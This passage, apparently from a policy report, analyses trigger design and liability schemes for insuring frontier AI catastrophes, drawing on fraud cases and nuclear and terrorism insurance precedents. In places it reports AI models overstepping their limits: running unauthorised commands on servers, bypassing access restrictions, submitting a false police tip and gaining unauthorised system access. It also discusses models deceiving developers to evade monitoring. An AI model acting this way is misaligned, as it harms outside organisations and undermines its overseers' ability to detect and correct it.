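The insurer and the developer have to agree on a payout for each scenario and on a measurement that shows within days that the scenario has happened. Leung and colleagues conclude that the market has no accepted parametric trigger for AI, which they say is why nobody has issued a catastrophe bond for the failure of a widely used model. The obvious triggers, such as an outage or a decision to roll back a model, may not correspond to the insured loss. No outside agency declares that a model update has gone wrong, as one does for a hurricane, and there is no obvious scale for the severity of the failure.

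### The candidates

The table compares seven possible indices for a policy sold to a frontier developer.

| Index | Who measures it | How soon | Grows with the harm? | Ties the harm to AI? | Who gains by moving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider outage | Monitoring firms | Hours | Only for losses from downtime | Only for losses from downtime | The developer |
| Withdrawal or rollback | The developer, or a regulator that orders it | Days to months | No | Partly | The developer |
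| Legally required report | The developer | Days after discovery | Weakly | Yes | The developer, in either direction |
| Dangerous action by a model | The developer, from its logs | Days to months | No | Yes | The developer |
| Evaluation scores | Testing organisations | Before any incident | No | No | The developer |
| Affected users or machines | Software and security companies | Days | Roughly | No | The policyholder |
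| Industry-wide claims | An agency that collects insurers' figures | Weeks to years | Yes | Only if insurers record AI as a cause | Insurers that hold the cover |

Outages are the easiest index to measure, but a longer outage can mean that a model did less harm while it was running. If a model starts giving hospitals wrong doses, a careful developer who switches it off within an hour will have a long outage and few injured patients, while a careless one who leaves it on for a week will have no outage and more injured patients.

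A rollback trigger has a similar problem. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering, and a policy that paid for any rollback would have paid out. Insurance against the cost of a withdrawal could make developers less reluctant to pull a dangerous model, but they also retire old models for commercial reasons, and a payout would tempt them to call that a safety measure. The contract could count only withdrawals that a regulator orders, but payment would then have to wait for the regulator. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once users have downloaded it.

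Evaluation scores are better suited to setting premiums than to triggering payments. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a Catastrophic Risk Index, built on the work of testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, that would raise or lower each developer's premium. The score would fail as a trigger because it measures what a model might do and need not change when the model does it. A policy that paid out for a bad score would also reward a developer for neglecting safety.

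Ease of measurement may already influence which AI risks insurers cover. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents from 2024 to 2026 that found no recorded case of model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy. Yet insurers advertise seven products that cover drift, for which an error rate is a ready-made index. Only three products cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

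### Reports that the law requires

Under incident-reporting laws, a developer files an official report linking a particular harm to its own model. Two sets of rules are in force, and a third is due to take effect in January.

| Rule | Status | Deadline for the first report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
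| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Reporting duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns that its model was involved | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU deadlines come from the code of practice, which developers can choose to sign. The code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. If a developer learns of its model's role straight away, the first report could arrive about as quickly as a CCRIF payment.

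The reports contain much less information about the size of the loss. SB 53 covers four kinds of incident. The first is death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the files that make up the trained model). The second is death or injury after the developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases such a risk, even if nobody is hurt.

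A policy that paid for any SB 53 report would therefore pay the same amount for a billion-dollar disaster as for a harmless deception. The policy could cover only some of the four kinds of incident, but California does not require the developer to estimate the dollar loss for any of them. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so the insurer would need a contractual right to a copy. Bond investors would probably want the same right. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, similar to the US securities regulator's rules for cyber incidents. Disclosures under those rules are public, so an insurer would not have to negotiate access to them.

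### Dangerous actions, affected machines and industry claims

A contract could also make an AI system's action the trigger for payment. AI Frontiers gives the example of a system gaining access on its own to resources above a set amount. This would tie the payment closely to AI, but a dangerous action often does little damage.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reports that the cases had minimal impact. If a hybrid contract with a threshold of $100 million had defined its trigger as a model running unauthorised commands on someone else's server,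 the insurer could have owed at least $100 million for almost no damage.

The number of affected machines follows the damage more closely, and it can be available quickly. The day after the CrowdStrike failure, Microsoft published an estimate that it had hit 8.5 million Windows devices. Dividing Parametrix's estimate of the insured loss by this number gives $64 to $127 per machine. An insurer could build a payment formula from such figures, but the cost per machine may be very different in the next incident. An attack that disables 5,000 hospital computers could do more harm than one that disables a million home laptops. The count also doesn't show whether an AI system was involved.

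Industry-wide claims measure the insured loss directly. AI Frontiers says a trigger based on them avoids disputes over which company caused the loss. But it may also weaken each developer's incentive to be careful, because all developers share the cost of one developer's failure. Insurers would also need to know which claims involve AI, and Allianz says most insurers are not set up to record this. Trout and colleagues recommend a shared incident database with standard categories, which would be a necessary first step. Even then, early estimates might be too imprecise. CyberCube's first range for the Amazon outage, $38 million to $581 million, would not have shown whether the loss had passed a $200 million trigger.

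### The closest candidates

An outage index is good enough for losses from downtime, and insurers already use one. For harm to other people, the most promising trigger combines the number of affected machines with a legally required report. The count measures the size of the incident, and the report shows that a particular model was involved.

Requiring both the count and the report would sharply reduce false payments. In the earlier example with ten large losses in 1,000 policy-years, a single trigger led to nine correct payments and about 50 wrong ones. If the count and the report each performed that well and their errors were independent, requiring both would lead to about eight correct payments and only two or three wrong ones. The errors would probably not be fully independent, because a developer might file a report as a precaution after any large cyberattack in the news, but the improvement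 would still be large.

The combined trigger would miss about two of the ten large losses instead of one, but under a hybrid contract the policyholder could still claim for the verified loss, up to a cap.

Known events give a rough idea of how this trigger would behave. It would have paid for neither the CrowdStrike failure nor the incidents in Anthropic's October report, which is correct for AI cover. The CrowdStrike count was enormous, but the cause was a faulty update from a security company. The count for the incidents in Anthropic's report was close to zero, so they would not have triggered payment even if a law had required a report.

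A harder case is a campaign in which criminals use a model to attack 100,000 businesses. Security companies could count the victims within days, but the developer might need months to find the criminals' accounts in its logs. If the criminals ran an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer would have no logs to search.

Leung and colleagues expect catastrophe bonds for AI only once there is enough incident data to define a trigger. They are right about the current market, but a trigger could conceivably work where the damage is visible and the developer knows that its model was involved. The cloud outage bonds suggest that investors may not insist on a catastrophe first, since Hannover Re sold all three before any outage had lasted long enough to cause a payout. But short cloud outages are common, so Parametrix has had plenty of practice measuring them. Nobody has had similar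 practice with a combined count and report for AI.

### Rain gauges in Colorado

A trigger also has to withstand tampering by people who would profit from it. For example, US crop insurance offers ranchers a policy based only on rainfall. It pays if rainfall in a 17-mile grid square falls below a chosen share of its long-run average, such as 80%, even if the grass has grown well (Colorado Sun, 2024). Each square has at least four reliable weather stations, so a single broken gauge should not decide a claim.

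Two ranchers from Springfield, Colorado, got around this by tampering with many gauges. Between July 2016 and June 2017, they and their helpers covered gauges with farm equipment and a cake pan, filled them with silicone and cut their wires. They had collected about $3 million by the end of that period.

Weather experts had noticed storm clouds passing over gauges that recorded no rain, and technicians had filed more than a dozen repair tickets. But the local weather office did not suspect fraud until it heard from crop insurance investigators who had noticed warning signs in the claims. Prosecutors indicted the ranchers in May 2023, almost six years after the payments. They agreed to pay $3.1 million in restitution and $3.5 million to settle civil claims, and received prison sentences of two and six months (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers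 Sentenced to Federal Prison*).

The fraud may have been much larger. A former farmhand told the government that it had gone on since at least 2010. He was a less reliable witness because he had blackmailed one of the ranchers, and legal time limits kept prosecutors from going back far enough to test his account fully.

### An arranged default

Credit default swaps work like insurance against a company's failure to pay its debts. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the company defaults. In 2018 this market faced a default that a company had agreed to in advance.

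GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, had bought credit default swaps on the struggling US homebuilder Hovnanian. It then offered Hovnanian a cheap loan, and Hovnanian agreed to default on a small part of its debt. The default would have triggered payouts on $333 million of GSO's swaps, according to BloombergQuint's *Canyon’s Friedman Laments GSO’s ‘Unseemly’ Hovnanian Swaps Deal* (2018). According to Mondaq, a missed payment of only $1 million was enough to trigger a standard contract. Hovnanian could therefore miss a payment large enough to trigger the swaps without setting off defaults on the rest of its debt.

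The hedge fund Solus, which had sold swaps on Hovnanian, asked a court to block the deal, but the court initially refused in January 2018. In April, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US market regulator, warned in their *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events* (2018) that such defaults "may constitute market manipulation." Hovnanian still missed the interest payment in May, but one of its own affiliates held the notes, so the default hurt no outside lender.

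GSO and Solus settled the dispute at the end of May. BloombergQuint's *Blackstone, Solus Settle Fight Over Hovnanian CDS Trade* (2018) reports that Hovnanian paid the missed interest, made no settlement payment and kept its cheap financing. The company whose decision moved the index therefore gained overall.

The regulator counted 14 opportunistic strategies in the swaps market over two and a half years, according to Jones Day's *CFTC Scrutiny of Opportunistic CDS Strategies Extends Beyond Manufactured Credit Events* (2019). In some, a seller of swaps lent a company enough to postpone its default until the contracts expired. Buyers could also increase the payout by having the company issue bonds that traded below face value. The industry changed its standard contract in July 2019, but Jones Day points out that the change covered only a few of these strategies.

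### A weather station in Paris

In the most recent case, tampering is suspected but not proven. The betting site Polymarket settled bets on Paris's daily high temperature using a Météo-France weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of April 15, 2026, the station's reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, after a similar jump on April 6. Traders had bet about $1.4 million in total on the two days, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

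One trader made a profit of $21,398 on a bet of $119. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that no other station in the area recorded the rise in temperature. Users of online forums suggested that someone had heated the device with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. Météo-France inspected the equipment and filed a complaint with the airport police, who were still investigating in late April.

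Ruben Hallali, whose company certifies parametric insurance for clients at the airport, was one of the people who reported the readings. He said he spotted the problem quickly because he watches that station closely for his work. On April 19, Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, but it still had no second station for comparison.

### What exposed these indices

Changing the index took a cake pan in one case, a missed $1 million payment in another and perhaps a hairdryer in the third, and each cost far less than the payout. The cost of changing an index matters more than who owns the instrument, because the rain gauges and the Paris station belonged to public agencies, which are supposed to be the safest source of data for a parametric contract.

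Extra measurements did more to expose the manipulation than to prevent it. Four stations per square did not stop the ranchers, but they gave investigators a mismatch between the clouds and the gauge readings to look into. In Paris, comparison with neighbouring stations made the jump look suspicious at once. Hallali's role also suggests that it helps to have someone whose business depends on accurate data.

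Hovnanian, by contrast, really did miss a payment, and the dispute was over whether it should have been allowed to do so on purpose. Better measurement would not have helped, because there was no false reading to expose.

An AI developer would be in much the same position as Hovnanian. The developer decides whether to roll back a model, writes the incident report, and often holds the only logs that show what the model did. It could trigger some of the candidate indices without falsifying anything.

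Leung and colleagues rate the moral hazard of an AI catastrophe bond as low, but they are rating a bond that protects insurers, who do not control the model provider. The low rating would not apply to the bonds AI Frontiers proposes, which developers would sponsor themselves.

### Incentives in both directions

Reporting an incident could bring a developer a payout, but also fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Whether the payout outweighs the harm to the developer depends on the size of the incident.

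A trigger based only on developers' reports could pay for too many small incidents and too few of the very large ones that the hybrid contract is meant for. Suppose a policy pays at least $100 million once the developer files a qualifying report. Reporting a minor incident might cost the developer $10 million, so it would gain $90 million by describing the incident as serious enough to qualify. But if an incident could make the developer liable for $3 billion and the policy pays at most $1 billion, a developer that thought it could hide its model's role would be $2 billion better off staying silent.

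The size of the legal penalty also matters. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is trivial next to either sum, but the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover could change the decision, since it would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

Large incidents are also harder to hide, since victims, security researchers and the police all look for the cause. Without insurance, a developer bears the costs of reporting an incident and gains nothing from it. A moderate payout could offset some of those costs and lead developers to report more incidents. But the right payout depends on how much reporting would cost the developer, which only the developer can estimate well.

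The insurer's side also has incentives to manipulate the trigger. An investor who owned both the catastrophe bond and shares in the developer would lose money on both if the developer reported an incident, and might press it to delay the report. Sellers of credit default swaps have similarly paid companies to postpone their defaults.

### When nobody notices the incident

Even an honest developer can be slow to report an incident because it doesn't know one has happened. Anthropic's October report includes an incident from July 18, when the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model came across a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip. Anthropic had told it not to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent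 Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable," though they described it as two months.

The tip had been in the website's records, marked as spam. The police could have found the form there, but the information that an AI model had filled it in came from Anthropic, and nothing the police have described would have revealed it.

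An earlier case took even longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of its models' actions. The scan missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic identified only in August, while preparing material for METR, and these contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

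The legal deadlines would not have shortened this delay, because California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that discovered a January incident in August could report it that month and still be on time. The insurance contract would also have to specify whether the date of the action or the date of discovery determines which year's policy pays.

Both cases involved tests and little damage, so they do not show that a catastrophe would go unnoticed for months. If an attack shut down a hospital network, people would know within hours. Finding out that a model had taken part, and which one, would probably take longer. For gradual harm, such as a coding assistant that adds security flaws to its customers' software, both the damage and the cause could stay hidden. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm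 that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Since the company evidently doesn't yet consider that monitoring reliable enough, an insurer shouldn't either.

### Safeguards and their costs

An insurer could require several independent sources to agree. Suppose three organisations each have an 80% chance of recognising a large AI incident within two weeks. If all three must agree, the trigger has only a 51% chance of firing in that time. If two are enough, the chance is 90%, and anyone trying to manipulate the trigger still has to mislead two organisations instead of one. These figures assume that the organisations work independently, but they are effectively a single source if all three wait for the developer's announcement.

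The contract could instead leave the decision to a public official, as some nuclear and terrorism laws do. The developer could no longer trigger the payment by itself, but the policyholder would have to wait for the official to act.

Third-party logging would deal with the developer's control of the evidence. An outside company could keep a copy of the logs, or the developer could regularly send it a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a record. The fingerprint would be inexpensive and reveal nothing about users. A full copy would be more useful but would give criminals another place to steal a huge amount of private data. Neither would guarantee quick detection. Anthropic had all the transcripts it needed to find the January incident but didn't know which ones to search.

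Logs are less of a problem if the policyholder is a business that uses the model rather than its developer. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with model providers to track how policyholders use AI. The provider would then hold evidence about another company's claim, although it might still prefer not to blame its own model.

Penalties can make manipulation unprofitable if the chance of being caught is high enough. The Colorado ranchers had to pay $6.6 million after taking about $3.1 million. Leaving prison aside, anyone who expected at least a 47% chance of being caught would have expected to lose money on the fraud. If a developer that obtained $100 million through a false report only had to return it and pay a $1 million fine, the fraud would be profitable on average unless the chance of being caught was above 99%. The contract should therefore require repayment of a multiple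 of the payout. But an honest developer might then delay its report until it was certain, and a bankrupt one could not repay anything.

The insurer could also make the payment rise gradually. If a policy pays $100 million once an incident affects a million machines, a policyholder with 990,000 affected machines could gain $100 million by adding 10,000 false ones. If the policy instead pays $100 for every affected machine, the policyholder would gain only $1 million by adding them. However, it would then gain from exaggerating an incident of any size. Lopez and Nkameni's contract cannot remove the jump entirely, because every index payment is at least s.

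A delayed top-up would limit what anyone could gain before the facts are known. If the index indicates a payment of $240 million, the insurer might pay $60 million within days and the remaining $180 million once investigators confirm that the model contributed to the harm. AI Frontiers suggests a stricter version, with the money held in escrow until a court rules. With a top-up, the initial $60 million would give the developer cash for its most urgent costs, and investigators would only have to establish the cause, not value every loss. But three quarters of the money would arrive late, and Trout and colleagues think the cause is the hardest part of an AI claim to investigate.

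Finally, the insurer could pay the victims directly. The money would reach the people who need it, and the developer would gain less from exaggerating an incident. It would still gain something if the payment reduced what it owed the victims, and victims could have their own reasons to exaggerate. The insurer would also need to know whom to pay. That is feasible for hospitals or utilities that enrol in advance, as the customers of the women's bank in Papua New Guinea did, but slow for members of the public whom nobody has identified yet. A developer that receives none of the money also has less reason to report incidents or buy the cover, unless the law requires it to.

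## Liability schemes: legal precedents and proposals for frontier AI

Suppose criminals use a developer's model to shut down 200 hospitals, and each hospital loses $2 million. If the developer has an index policy, its insurer might owe it $240 million within weeks, before any court has decided whether the developer owes the hospitals $400 million, a smaller sum or nothing. A liability insurer would wait for a settlement or a judgment, because a liability policy pays only what the policyholder owes to others.

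### Insurance law and early payment

Insurance law generally requires an insurable interest, meaning the buyer must stand to lose if the insured event happens. Without this rule, anyone could bet on a stranger's house burning down. A frontier developer would easily meet this requirement, because a serious incident could lead to lawsuits, repair costs and lost customers.

The rule against profiting from insurance is harder to meet. In *Castellain v Preston*, an English case from 1883, fire damaged a house after its owner had agreed to sell it. The insurer paid him £330, but the buyer still paid the full price, and the court let the insurer recover the payment. A developer that collected $240 million and then won its case against the hospitals would have made a similar profit. Lopez's warning that French law might treat an overpayment as unjustified enrichment could also apply here.

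To reduce this problem, the parties could insure the developer's own costs, such as restoring service and investigating the attack, which it bears whether or not it is liable. But those costs would probably be far below $240 million. The parties could also use a derivative, such as a swap, instead of an insurance policy. The buyer of a credit default swap can be paid without suffering a loss, although this also helped make Hovnanian's arranged default profitable.

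If the developer goes bankrupt, cash that already belongs to it is normally available to all its creditors, so the hospitals might receive little of it. Many legal systems give victims a stronger claim on a liability policy. In the UK, for example, they can claim directly from an insolvent company's liability insurer. An index policy for the developer's own benefit might not count as liability insurance, so the contract should put the payout in trust or name the victims as recipients.

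The hospitals could avoid these problems by buying index cover for their own losses. The developer would then bear none of the cost unless the hospitals' insurer could recover it from the developer. An indemnity insurer can usually take over its policyholder's claim against whoever caused the loss. An index insurer might need a specific contract term to do the same, because its payment doesn't match the loss.

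The Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents, lets insurers make emergency payments without asking victims to give up the right to sue, according to the text published by GovInfo. These payments are not an admission of liability, and they reduce any later settlement or judgment by the same amount. Under such a rule, a hospital that received $300,000 early and won $2 million in court would get another $1.7 million.

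### The layers of nuclear cover

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. It caps the liability of plant owners and requires them to show that they could pay up to the cap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
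| Industry contributions | All reactor owners, after the accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | All reactor owners, if the first two layers may not be enough | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in total |
| Further relief | Whoever Congress chooses | Not fixed |

The first layer is cheap, costing a site with one reactor an average of $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover, or about 0.2% of the amount covered.

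The second layer is much larger but could take years to collect. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), operators owe at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, which might slow payments to the public. At that rate, paying the full contribution takes more than six years, and the first two layers together supply only about $2.8 billion in the first year. The last layer is a promise that Congress will consider further relief. Lerner and Tanzman (2014), in *Making Victims Whole*, call it essentially "a statement of good intentions" because one Congress cannot bind the next.

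The second layer also depends on having many reactors. To raise the same $15 billion from five frontier AI developers, a similar law would have to charge each of them $3 billion. A serious accident could also damage all five businesses just when they had to pay.

European countries use a similar arrangement under the Paris Convention, with at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) uses these schemes as a model for AI but predicts disputes over which events would count as an insurable "AI incident". A dispute of this kind arose under the Price-Anderson Act, even though the Act's definition relies on physical measurements.

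### Three Mile Island

If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" under the act, victims don't have to prove that the plant's owner was negligent, and they may have longer to sue. They still have to prove that the accident caused their loss and how large the loss was. The declaration therefore makes a lawsuit easier to win but doesn't trigger a payout by itself.

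The definition requires both substantial radiation outside the site, for example a whole-body dose above 20 rem, and substantial damage to people or property there, for example $5 million or more. The radiation requirement resembles an index, and the damage requirement resembles a loss threshold.

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on March 28, 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) decided 385 days later that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. It said the objective tests were meant to allow a decision soon after an accident, but before deciding it had appointed a staff panel, held a public hearing and invited comments on the panel's report.

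The result of the radiation test was clear. The staff estimated doses for a hypothetical person who kept moving to wherever exposure was highest, and even those were generally between a quarter and a twenty-fifth of the limits. The damage test was much harder to apply because residents were claiming for mental suffering, lost business and lower property values, and the commission thought only long litigation could establish those amounts. It made no finding on damage because the accident had already failed the radiation test.

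Radiation was easy to measure but a poor guide to residents' losses. People had left home and businesses had lost customers because of what might happen at the plant. An AI incident could have the same basis risk. Hospitals that switched off a suspect model as a precaution could lose a lot of money even if the model had harmed few patients.

The commission later tried and failed to improve the definition. In 1985, it proposed three alternatives, two of which lowered the whole-body dose threshold from 20 rem to 5. Travers (2000), in *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*, recommended keeping the old criteria because Congress had meant them for exceptional events. Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* criticised the outcome, which came 21 years after the group had asked for a change. The lower threshold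 would not have helped the residents, because the highest dose anyone received was probably about 0.075 rem.

### Payments without a finding

The nuclear insurers sent adjusters the day after the accident, without waiting for the commission. They opened an office on March 31 and paid out almost $12,000 that day. By April 2, they had advanced money to 2,400 people. Lerner and Tanzman report a total of about $1.2 million for 3,170 evacuation claims, an average of roughly $380. Another 636 people received just over $92,000 for lost wages. The insurers asked families to return whatever they didn't spend, and recipients sent back several thousand dollars.

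These payments were faster than CCRIF's 14-day target and required neither an index nor an official finding. The insurers knew which plant was responsible and roughly who had left home, and they could judge what a family needed for a few nights away. With $140 million of cover available, paying the wrong person a few hundred dollars hardly mattered.

The larger claims took much longer. In September 1981, the insurers agreed to pay $20 million for economic losses and $5 million for a public health fund. By 1997, they had spent $42 million on settlements and $28 million on expenses, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The early payments equaled only about 3% of the settlements, but they arrived when families needed to pay for somewhere to stay.

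### Terrorism certification and the Boston Marathon bombing

The US terrorism insurance programme also depends on an official finding, the certification of an attack. After September 11, 2001, insurers largely stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share their losses from it. Under the 2025 terms, as given in the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible once the industry's losses from certified attacks pass $200 million in a year. The programme covers at most $100 billion a year.

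The Treasury secretary has to certify the attack first, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security. Under the criteria in the U.S. Treasury's *The Process for Certifying an “Act of Terrorism”* (2015), the act must be violent or dangerous, cause damage in the United States (or to certain U.S. aircraft, ships or missions abroad), and be part of an effort to coerce the public or influence the government. Insured property and casualty losses must exceed $5 million. The secretary's decision is final, and no court can review it.

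Sartain (2025) told Congress in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* that the Treasury had never certified an attack under the Act. The country has had no attack on the scale of September 11 since the programme began, so the lack of certifications doesn't prove that officials avoid the decision. The Boston Marathon bombing is better evidence of how the process can go wrong.

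Two bombs killed three people and injured more than 260 at the Boston Marathon on April 15, 2013. Seventeen months later, according to Insurance Journal (2014), the Treasury still said the secretary "has not determined" that the bombing was an act of terrorism, and it never explained why.

This mattered even without any federal payment, because private policies used the same definition. According to RIMS, an association of risk managers quoted in Claims Journal (2023), businesses with terrorism cover could not claim on it because their policies typically required certification. Businesses without it might have had their ordinary claims refused if certification had come later, because ordinary policies generally exclude certified terrorism. Either decision would have favored one group over the other, but the delay left both unsure whether their claims would be paid.

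GAO, the US government's audit agency, interviewed insurers, and most said that another such silence could leave them unsure whether to pay and at risk of breaking state claims-handling laws.

In 2015, seven of the nine parties that commented on the process either recommended a deadline or thought one would be reasonable. Their suggestions ranged from less than 30 days to 90 days. The Treasury resisted an inflexible deadline because it might need the results of a criminal investigation, which is reasonable because the definition depends on the attackers' motive. A trigger that required proof of an AI model's role could cause the same delay.

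In June 2026, the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 for a bill that would extend the programme to 2034 (Snape, *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop*). Starting in 2029, the bill would raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would also write into law an existing rule that the Treasury must publish a notice within 30 days of starting a review. Policyholders would learn from the notice that a review had begun, but not when it would end. A competing Senate bill leaves out the certification changes.

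Officials sometimes act quickly. The president declared an emergency within seven hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. That declaration released federal help without deciding who was liable or what private policies covered. An official finding that a particular company's model had caused a disaster would affect lawsuits, share prices and the developer's customers, so a regulator would have good reasons to wait. If an AI insurance contract has to rely on an official finding, it should use one with as few other consequences as possible.

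### Emergency payments at Fukushima and in the Gulf of Mexico

The payments at Three Mile Island were small, but other companies have made early payments after much larger disasters. About 160,000 people left their homes after a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011. Japanese law made the plant's owner, TEPCO, strictly liable, so victims did not have to prove negligence. TEPCO began making provisional payments in April.

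The main claims process went badly at first. In September, TEPCO sent out 60,000 claim packages, each with a 56-page form and a 156-page instruction booklet. Claimants also had to waive the right to challenge the amount. More than a month later, only 7,100 individuals had filed a claim. For the next round, TEPCO cut the form to four pages and dropped the waiver. By 2013, more than 10,000 employees were working on compensation. Strict liability established who was responsible but did not make the losses easier to verify.

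One part of the scheme resembled parametric insurance. TEPCO paid evacuees a fixed 100,000 yen a month, about $1,000, for the distress of displacement, without measuring each person's distress. Like index payments, such fixed payments are quick because they don't require assessing individual losses, but they also carry basis risk.

TEPCO's insurance did not cover the loss because the policy excluded earthquakes and tsunamis. The law had required 120 billion yen of financial security, but by January 2014 a fund supported by the government and the nuclear industry had provided about 28 times that amount. An early payment scheme can start without enough money for the whole loss, but it needs another source of funding for the rest.

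BP set aside money much earlier. Its Deepwater Horizon well began leaking into the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. In June, while the well was still leaking, BP agreed after negotiations with the White House to put $20 billion in escrow, where an independent party holds money until certain conditions are met. An independent claims office opened in August. For three months, it offered emergency payments without requiring victims to give up any claims. Those who had received one could later take a quick final payment of $5,000, or $25,000 for a business, if they agreed not to sue. A court did not approve the main economic settlement until December 2012. The escrow helped victims quickly because the claims office could pay them from it before the litigation ended.

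### Catastrophe bonds with an escrow account

Reti and Weil proposed in AI Frontiers in January 2026 that frontier developers sponsor catastrophe bonds. They think the most practical early design may combine a technical trigger with a court decision. The money would go into escrow when the trigger is met, and the final payout would follow once a court confirms the developer is liable.

The escrow deals with much of the legal mismatch. The developer can't profit from a payout limited to what the court awards, and its other creditors can't reach the money. But although the escrow would secure the money within weeks, victims such as the hospitals in the opening example might not receive it for years, about as long as they would wait under a liability policy.

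A separate company already holds a catastrophe bond's money, so the escrow mainly prevents that company from returning it to investors when the bond matures. This is useful if a five-year lawsuit follows a three-year bond, but investors would want compensation for the delay. If they required 10% to 14% a year, five years in escrow would cost 50% to 70% of the sum held.

An escrow makes the trigger easier to design because a false alarm only ties up investors' money temporarily. The parties can therefore set the trigger low enough to catch nearly every serious incident, which would be far too expensive in a contract that paid out at once. They would also have to decide what happens if the case settles, because a settlement may not include a court finding of liability.

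Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the bond's value a year, since nobody has the data to calculate it. They add four to six times the expected loss as compensation for an uncertain new risk, which brings the annual cost to between 10% and 14%. That loading of 400% to 600% compares with about 170% for Jamaica's latest bond.

If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is at most 1% of the $50 billion threshold that Trout and colleagues use for a societal-scale disaster. If the developers saved the $50 million a year instead, they would have as much money within seven to ten years, even without interest, but the bond provides the full cover from the first day. Reti and Weil regard their figure as a floor, and think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if regulators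 required the cover and investors gained confidence.

Growth may be hard because AI risk suits catastrophe bond investors less well than hurricane risk does. A hurricane in Jamaica has little effect on the stock market, but an AI disaster could sharply lower the price of technology shares, so investors would lose money on both their bonds and their shares. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares, although that would add to the cost.

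### Strict liability, a mutual and a government backstop

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a law closer to the nuclear model. Developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Their liability would be capped and exclusive, so victims would claim against the developer rather than every company in the supply chain. Developers would have to buy insurance to cover this liability.

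This would remove the argument over negligence and make it clearer whom to sue. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused their loss and how much they lost, as they would after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Someone would also have to decide which events qualify. Including near misses makes sense for safety, but it requires judging what could easily have happened, which is harder than reading a radiation monitor. The definition therefore suits a liability law better than an index trigger.

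Two years later, Trout and colleagues outlined layered insurance for AI catastrophes. Frontier developers would insure one another through a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. Catastrophe bonds could add money from investors, and the government would cover losses beyond what the private sector could bear. They also suggested that if a disaster bankrupted the responsible developer, the law could make the rest of the industry pay some of the remaining liability.

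Trout and colleagues expect little from catastrophe bonds. They provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, and they are expensive because investors have to put up the full amount in advance. Others have suggested that bond prices would show how dangerous investors think AI is. Reti and Weil argue that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Trout and colleagues reply that developers know much more about their systems than investors do, so someone still has to set standards, audit the developers and assess the risk before a bond can have a sensible price.

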